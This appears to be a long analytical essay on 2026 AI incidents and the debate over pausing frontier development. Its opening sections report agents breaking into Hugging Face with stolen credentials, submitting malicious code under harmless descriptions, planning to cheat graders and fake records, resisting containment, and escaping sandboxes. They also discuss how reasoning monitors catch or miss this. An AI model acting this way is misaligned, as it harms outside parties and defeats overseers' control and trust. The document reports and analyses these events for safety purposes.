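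The behaviour also appeared in more than one company's models. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real targets in AISI's tests, and METR notes reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, but it is hard to believe that AISI, which has no model to sell, or Hugging Face, which called the police, would take part in one.

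Both readings are partly right, because the agents' conduct was a real failure of alignment and ordinary carelessness turned it into a break-in. Better precautions would probably have prevented this attack, but companies have to keep taking those precautions in every test and training run, while they are in a hurry and their models are getting better at finding any that were missed. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that present models make loss-of-control incidents possible. It paused some of its training afterwards.

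### Where the incidents fall on the scale

All three cases look like deviations, the lowest of the three grades on the scale of Stix and colleagues. Nobody has shown damage close to $1.4 billion, where the next grade begins, and people ended each incident within days of finding it. AISI's case barely counts even as a deviation, since AISI knows of no harm.

The Hugging Face attack is the closest to the boundary. The best argument for calling it a bounded loss of control, as Pistillo and colleagues do, is that the agents were hard to contain. They came back after OpenAI rebuilt the library, and a different model's agents could continue the first agents' work. But OpenAI did not yet know what it was trying to contain. Once it knew, it cut off the agents within about a day, except for the stray version it found later. No incident comes close to a strict loss of control, which is permanent.

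The scale doesn't cover the training runs of May and June, which harmed nobody outside OpenAI. These runs may matter more than the break-in for control over AI development, because a company that doesn't know what behavior its training rewards can't fully decide what it is building.

### Whether people could catch the next one

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the test is an easy one because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, and a new kind of misbehaviour might look different.

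The July agents also wrote with unusual openness about cheating and faking records, even though a grader with their full transcripts could have seen those plans. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that the models may have written without regard to who would read their reasoning because OpenAI doesn't train on it. Pachocki has warned that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring written reasoning, so newer models may reveal less. If that continues, investigators of a similar attack by a later model could learn much less from the same number of transcripts.

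An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. The 27 June alarm worked, and staff correctly identified its cause, but they let the test continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It is also working on systems that would automatically shut down a test if nobody responds.

Beyond a certain scale, people can't do this kind of investigation without AI. Many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says that without them, an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

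It also says the AI analysts were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

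The companies are counting on AI systems to help people oversee other AI systems and find out what went wrong with them, and this was a small trial of that approach. It saved the researchers an enormous amount of time but left them depending on summaries that they could only spot-check, much like the forty researchers in the hypothetical company. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack it was analysing. METR saw no sign that the model lied about its findings, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

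METR's investigation left out some of the most important questions: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. OpenAI set the investigation's dates, agreed its seven questions and could redact what was not already public, though METR says its report notes any redaction that left out something important to its conclusions. METR had called for independent investigators to examine root causes of this kind and, according to The Decoder, estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI has so far provided the only detailed account of how its training produced these agents.

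## Why companies continue when they say they should slow down

Over nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, prompted by an essay by Amodei (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Ten days later his company released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, and by the end of November OpenAI and Google had also released new frontier models. The executives may still have meant what they said, because a company can want everyone to slow down but still conclude that it should continue as long as its rivals do.

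### A race between two companies

The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. Two equally advanced companies each choose once whether to race or pause. If only one races, it gets a prize worth 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race or both pause, each gets 5. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each company also loses an amount C. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if one does and 5% if neither does.

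If C is 20, a company that races alone has an 85% chance of a prize of 10 and a 15% chance of losing 20, which is worth 8.5 − 3, or 5.5 on average. The other results follow in the same way:

| C | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.75 | 5.5 | −3 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 60 | 1.75 | −0.5 | −9 | −8 | Do what the rival does |
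| 120 | −1.25 | −9.5 | −18 | −20 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

If the rival pauses, racing adds 3.75 to the expected prize and 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so racing is the better choice if C is below 37.5 (3.75 / 0.10). If the rival races, racing too adds 4 to the expected prize but only 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so it is the better choice if C is below 80 (4 / 0.05).

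Below 37.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing but both end up worse off than if both had paused. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that people routinely describe the real race this way without checking whether the costs fit. Between 37.5 and 80, the game is a problem of trust. At 60, a company should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to pause, but at 40 it would need to be 89% sure.

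C is hard to estimate for a real company because it depends on whose losses the company's leaders count. A business can't lose much more than it owns, and the game already includes the loss of the prize. A board that thinks only of its shareholders would therefore put C far below 37.5, which is almost four times the whole prize. A chief executive who thinks a catastrophe could kill everyone, including her own family, might put it far above 80. The same company could therefore belong in either the top row or the bottom one.

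### The same choice between states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a more general version of this game. The paper is a preprint from KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, and its players are two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. It has four possible outcomes:

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause because they fear a catastrophe more than they want to win.
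- **Preemption:** both race because each fears the other's lead more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears being the only one to pause.
- **Subversion:** the state in front pauses, and the one behind races to overtake it.

The first three correspond to the rows of the table above. The fourth can arise only when one side has a lead.

Roussel and colleagues set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the cost of a catastrophe, C, against it. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. A state will pause in response to the other's pause if

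C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all). L is the chance that the other state wins if both make the same choice. σ (sigma) stands for uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is small, a little extra speed almost decides the race. A similar formula gives the cost at which a state pauses even if the other races. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these values:

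| Conditions | Pauses if the other does | Pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

So it takes less fear of catastrophe to make states pause when the prize is smaller or when they are less sure that anyone can win it. Political leaders' talk of a decisive race raises the level of fear needed. Aditya Sinha, in a column for The New Indian Express, quotes Donald Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". In this model, that amounts to setting W at 1.

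When one state has a lead, the leader may pause while the laggard races. For example, if the leader would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Sinha calls Amodei's September plan "a Subversion document" because it assumes that China will not stop and tries to hold it back with export controls on chips. He argues that in the model, a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The formula supports this, because a wider gap raises L for the laggard, so it takes slightly more fear to make it pause. But a wider gap also makes the laggard less likely to win, which is the purpose of export controls.

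The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the states in its model choose only once. Its 15% figure is its own interpretation of surveys that asked about different kinds of bad outcome. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper argues that states increasingly see a loss of control as harmful, and cites open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. More recent evidence is less encouraging. According to Sinha, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay.

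*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In its model, every player suffers the loss from a catastrophe whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out when a player decides whether to move first, and no amount of shared fear stops the race. A small change to the two-company game has a similar effect. If a single racing company already brings the chance of catastrophe to 20%, a company that pauses while its rival races gives up 4 without reducing the risk, and C no longer matters to that choice.

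The two papers therefore differ on whether one developer's restraint makes everyone safer. It probably does when there are two leading developers and each runs its own risky experiments. With six, one developer's pause removes a smaller share of the danger. Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be harder to sustain when there are more developers.

### Companies that can respond to each other

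Real companies choose their speed again every month and can react to their rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. While the better of the two firms' models is ahead of safety research, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profit.

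Even these firms may slow down. If both are level with safety research, they can advance together at its pace. A firm that moves ahead would earn more for a while, but it would expose itself to the disaster, and its rival would race to catch up. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high they can keep to the pace of safety research, and a permanent race is not an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

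The model also gives the risk above which both firms would be better off pacing than racing. Suppose their profits would grow by 20% a year at full speed, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. Pacing then lowers their annual growth by ten percentage points, so it is worthwhile if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 10% a year. That is high for an ordinary business risk, but close to some estimates by AI companies' own staff. Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, however, is for human extinction over a whole decade.

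Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A firm that speeds up can then build a larger lead before its rival notices. This applies directly to AI companies, which use models internally for months before releasing them.

*Why I think pause is impossible* disputes that the game lasts long enough for cooperation to work. Cooperation in a repeated game depends on future rounds, because a player that cheats now loses the benefits of cooperation later. If the first company to build superintelligence wins permanently, there are no later rounds in which the others can punish it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, only a disaster ends the game and a leading firm can always lose its lead. Companies that expect a permanent winner have much less reason to hold back, especially as they get closer to superintelligence.

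### The money

AI companies have a lot of money at stake. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most of any listing in history. In August, Reuters cited an unnamed source as saying that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. In late September, Axios put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Data centres cost money even when no one is training a new model in them, and investors have paid for future growth.

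But companies also have a financial reason to slow down. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of the same article, cites Reed Albergotti of Semafor, who argues that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so investors would see a clearer path to profit if the companies stopped spending billions on an endless race. A joint slowdown would suit companies that already lead the market, but not Nvidia, which sells the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with Amodei and Altman that the industry needs to slow down.

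Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for delaying its next model. Its shares rose 16% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, according to UA.News. But Anthropic also joined the MSCI stock indexes that day, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds then had to buy the shares, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the announcement. A delay in training also takes a long time to affect sales. UA.News cites a Yahoo Finance estimate that if the delay lasted beyond January, the effects might appear in the second half of 2027.

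### How long a lead lasts

In his November essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a company's lead over an American rival and between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese companies.

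These are one chief executive's estimates, and he has a reason to stress how damaging the delay is. Test scores confirm the gap but don't measure it in months. Claude Opus 5.5 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in September, with 58 points. Xiaomi, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, the highest of any open model in the comparison it cited.

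A company with a short lead could lose it by stopping, but a short lead also weakens a common argument for carrying on. Many people at AI companies believe that a careful company should stay in front because it can then set an example and slow down when the danger is greatest. Amodei calls setting an example a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei adds that the leading company has the most influence, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

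He also thinks that if democracies stopped, authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. Anthropic has made the same case in a paper about competition with China, arguing that democracies must lead because the countries in front can shape the rules for AI. Anthropic also argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example makes other companies copy its speed as well as its safety practices. That is a bad bargain if even the best practices are inadequate, as thezvi thinks they are. Amodei's own account also allows a company to influence the rest from second place, though with less force. His story about job candidates supports this, because it depends on Anthropic's reputation as an employer and not on having the best model.

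Another weakness of the plan to slow down later is that the American lead over China may be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the lead is "nowhere near that long". Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of work on alignment, but by his own figures, a lead of 6 to 12 months can't provide even that unless China slows down too or falls further behind.

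### What the companies stopped

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more dangerous. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported that under the new version it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. The game predicts this behavior for a company that might fear a catastrophe but does not trust its rivals. Pausing alone while level with them is the worst position in the first two rows of the table, and a company with a lead risks less by pausing.

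Yet by the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their work without an agreement that others would do the same.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models that it meant to deploy | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
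| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its summer pause in a post on 31 August, where it also said it had halted hacking tests by outside evaluators. Both companies were responding to that summer's incidents. On 19 August, Siegler wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that the frontier seemed "sort of paused" even though nobody had signed anything. The article compared this to the yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. AI companies had no such rule, and Musk's company had released Grok 4.6 a week before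 Siegler wrote.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its networks and monitoring, decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and restarted on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that frontier models in training may no longer use the internet, and that METR and Redwood Research announced in late October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

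OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, so the public got a new model only a few weeks later than the company had planned.

Competitors did not wait when OpenAI paused in September. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before it ended. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical commentary. These releases show how little an 11-day halt at one company slows the industry. They don't show that anyone sped up to exploit the pause, because companies start work on a model long before releasing it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the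 future*, published on 30 November, says that the pause had "a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI can't tell whether its rivals keep to comparable standards.

Anthropic's latest delay is longer. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that pre-training of the next model would not start until at least January. Amodei says no incident caused the delay, and it will last longer if he isn't satisfied with progress by then. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. But smaller research projects continue, which makes up for part of the lost time. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

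Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the original start date, as Tech Trenches complains, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. The company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, mentioned a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". False statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

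### Where the game fits and where it fails

The two-company game explains the February policy and why most pauses were short, but it explains less well why companies stopped at all. If racing were always the best choice, OpenAI would not have halted its most capable models while Anthropic and Google continued.

One reason is that the game offers only two choices, racing or pausing for good. A company that stops for 11 days loses part of its lead, not the whole prize, and it can start again. Some of the work it does during the pause also benefits the company. OpenAI could hardly keep training agents that broke out of its research systems, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic delayed its next model primarily to improve alignment and the security around its weights, the files of adjusted values that make up a model. If someone stole those files, Anthropic would lose much of what it had paid to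 build. Such pauses are in a company's own interest, so they are poor evidence that it would make a larger sacrifice to protect everyone else.

Companies' calls for a general slowdown also don't show how much they fear a catastrophe. OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know its rivals' standards fits a company in the middle row of the table, which would pause if it could trust the others. But a company in the top row would also like its rivals to pause, because it could then race alone and take the whole prize, so both kinds of company would publicly support a general slowdown. We could tell them apart only if a company was confident that its rivals had stopped and then had to decide whether to stop too. No company has been in that position so far, and competitors can't easily arrange it among themselves because antitrust law might forbid an agreement to pause, as Felstead (2026) explains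 in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

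## Whether to slow down, stop or carry on

A company's decision to pause for a few weeks leaves open what the whole industry should do. By late 2026, people were giving three main answers. Some wanted developers to keep improving their models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up, an approach its supporters call pacing. Others wanted them to stop, either until certain conditions were met or permanently. The US president and much of his administration wanted the companies to carry on.

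### Slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, divides their case into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks.

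Tim Fist and Saif Khan, who examined the claims for the institute, report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that there is evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but that it is less clear how much this will speed up AI or how severe the risks will be. They still think some preparation is warranted. People who disagree about timing can support the letter because it asks for an option, which is worth having even if the danger turns out to be remote.

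Amodei went further in September and said that companies must slow down. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with lasting, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
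3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second and third steps limit anyone's speed. The first lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises, and it is the only one Anthropic committed to at the time.

The endorsements from famous executives were narrower still. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as agreeing on the need to pace frontier development and promising to admit evaluators too. A day later he added that companies did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but outlined no policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors, but also wanted to "accelerate and spread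 the benefits of AI". In these posts, none of the three named a limit on the pace of development or a model that his company would hold back.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that a slower pace was needed. That same month, according to Freedom Bunker, his colleague Logan Kilpatrick said Google was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". The company released its four Gemini 4 models that autumn.

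The argument for pacing depends on what researchers could learn from current models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". OpenAI found that it had been rewarding certain habits before the Hugging Face break-in. This supports Amodei's view, because researchers could not have studied those habits in a model too weak to show them.

But Hubinger's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk is a judgement, and he doesn't say how much work remains. He admits that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and without one nobody there can know that two more years will be enough.

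A slower pace also helps only if somebody can tell when a model is safe enough to continue. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine a model's future dangers reliably, so companies might continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". In November Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, calls this "too fast". Congress could meet Yoon's objection by choosing a longer wait, but Westover and Sheffield's is harder to meet because it applies to development at any pace.

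### Stopping

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories did. Musk signed it and launched his own AI company the same year. The letter also asked companies and governments to use the pause to write shared safety rules. They could have done that whatever the models were capable of, even if Amodei is right that researchers would have learned little about alignment in those six months.

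The institute's next major appeal, in October 2025, had no time limit. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it. PauseAI, a campaign group that began in 2023, wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe.

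Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the starkest case for a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was working on alignment long before the present AI boom. They argue that developers don't choose the aims AI systems acquire in training, so a system may behave well while people can still correct it and pursue something else once they can't. Engineers learn from the failures of ordinary technology, but a failure with superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. If they are right, slowing down would only delay the catastrophe by a few years, unless someone made a scientific breakthrough in the meantime, which they don't expect soon.

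Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that AI which is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built it, so a careful company or a democratic country that built it first would lose control just as surely as a reckless one. He wants developers to build powerful tools that lack this combination, which would allow much of AI development to continue.

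The incidents of 2026 support part of this argument, because training did produce habits that OpenAI neither intended nor noticed. But people ended every incident, so these cases provide little evidence about whether people could recover from a first failure with a much more capable system.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist. Sanders said that when a car is heading for a cliff, "you hit the brakes". Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI and, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), publicly asked Amodei for his own estimate of the probability of doom. Representative Ted Lieu welcomed the evaluators but asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic can turn off its models and agents, "now and in the future".

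Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei's first reason counts only against a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to answer the writer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. If Amodei thinks it would, Mowshowitz argues, he should say so. If he would oppose even that pause, his other two reasons have to be enough on their own. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or would notice if it couldn't.

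The question is fair, and the answer would show what Amodei and MIRI disagree about. If he objects to a pause only because he thinks China would not join, they disagree mostly about diplomacy, and both should want governments to try for a treaty. If he would refuse even a pause that bound everyone, they disagree about whether present methods can make AI safe.

People who have drafted agreements for a worldwide halt admit that it would have serious drawbacks. The world would forgo some of the benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. A halt might also create new openings for authoritarian power, though its supporters expect it to create fewer than the present race will. It could also be hard to end. The 2025 appeal makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban, but some of the necessary experiments may need models more capable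 than the ban allows. If Pachocki is right that developing a good theory of generalisation will probably require help from more powerful AI, the halt that supporters describe as conditional could be permanent.

### Carrying on

Donald Trump denies the danger and thinks the race with China is too important to slow down. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said in a phone call that Nvidia's Jensen Huang took on stage at a conference. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also quotes his view that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He has conceded a need for "some regulation", according to *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*, a report by Argentina's Mejor Informado. His administration has also used export control law to block models. In June it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple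 of weeks because it feared that people could get round their safeguards against hacking.

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, opposes a pause solely because of competition with China. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI*. He thinks American defences would not matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

Others say that companies worried about their own models should slow down on their own. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need a joint slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, told developers to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He added that they face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

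Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it is weakest against the largest harms, because a company can't lose much more than it owns and nobody can sue after the worst ones. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability and add regulation.

The argument from China is stronger. If advanced AI determines who wins wars, a country that slows down alone may be unable to defend itself later. But this assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If nobody can control it, it matters much less who built it. The argument also assumes that China could overtake the United States, which is harder than staying close behind. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if China would have to push the frontier forward by itself.

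American agencies have unintentionally strengthened his point. In September they accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models, according to The Straits Times article *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, slowing American development would slow Chinese companies too. China's commerce ministry rejects the accusation as baseless. If it is right, Chinese companies could keep advancing while American ones slowed down, and Bessent has more reason to worry.

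Slowing down could also delay cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For a rough calculation of how much this should count, suppose AI will bring cures that save 20 million lives a year, about a third of all deaths. A year's delay would then mean 20 million more deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points (20 million divided by eight billion).

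If the danger is more than 10%, as Hubinger estimates, a year's delay would only have to remove about a fortieth of it to be justified, but if the danger is 0.1%, even removing all of it would not justify the delay. The calculation probably exaggerates the harm of waiting, because new drugs would still have to go through trials and scientists could keep using existing models during a slowdown.

### The cartel objection

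Many opponents of pacing suspect the motives behind it. Sacks called Amodei's proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, makes the longest case, arguing that a joint slowdown would save the leading companies money without letting a more ambitious rival overtake them, and that new rules would cost small companies more, relative to their size, than big ones.

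The article compares the plan to two episodes in American history. In the Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted trade associations that would keep prices high with the government's help. Earlier, railway companies lobbied for a rule requiring them all to publish their rates, which stopped cartel members from secretly undercutting each other. Amodei's inspectors would similarly reveal whether any company was breaking the agreement.

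The railway comparison identifies a real problem. Companies that agree to slow down need a way to catch cheats, just as a cartel does. They agree to limit different things, but limiting how fast products improve is uncomfortably close to limiting competition. A government avoids some of this if it sets the pace itself after hearing from people who don't own shares in the leading companies. But that creates another risk. After Amodei's second essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

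Amodei had already answered the charge that he wants to harm startups. He pointed out that SB 53, a California AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also said that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good answer for new companies, because one with no sales would be exempt however much it spent on training. The exemption may even be too generous if such a company's model is dangerous. The answer is weaker for a challenger that already earns $500 million, or for a developer that gives its models away and competes with Anthropic on price.

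The critics also contradict one another. Some say the leading companies want strong rules in order to make money, while Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If the rules would bankrupt these companies, they are not asking for them out of a desire for profit.

The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points to an earlier false alarm. In 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear that it would be used to produce fake news and spam. That model looks primitive today. The case shows that developers can overrate what they have made, but it is a limited comparison because GPT-2 did not break into anyone's servers.

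Critics on the other side think Anthropic wants too little regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the commercial race but doubts that the industry can police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. As a test, he proposes that somebody write the strong bill described in Amodei's second essay and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities. What his lobbyists do in 2027 will be better evidence of what he wants than either side's guesses about his character.

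### The reply from Beijing

Chinese officials responded within two days to Amodei's September essay, mainly to his call for Washington to keep withholding advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The commerce ministry treated the essay almost as American policy, calling it further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI".

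The state-backed Global Times called Amodei's slowdown plan a "Cold War playbook". According to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026), the newspaper claimed that Amodei wants to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. The newspaper also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control over AI worldwide. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports similar objections from Chinese researchers. Technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang said that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

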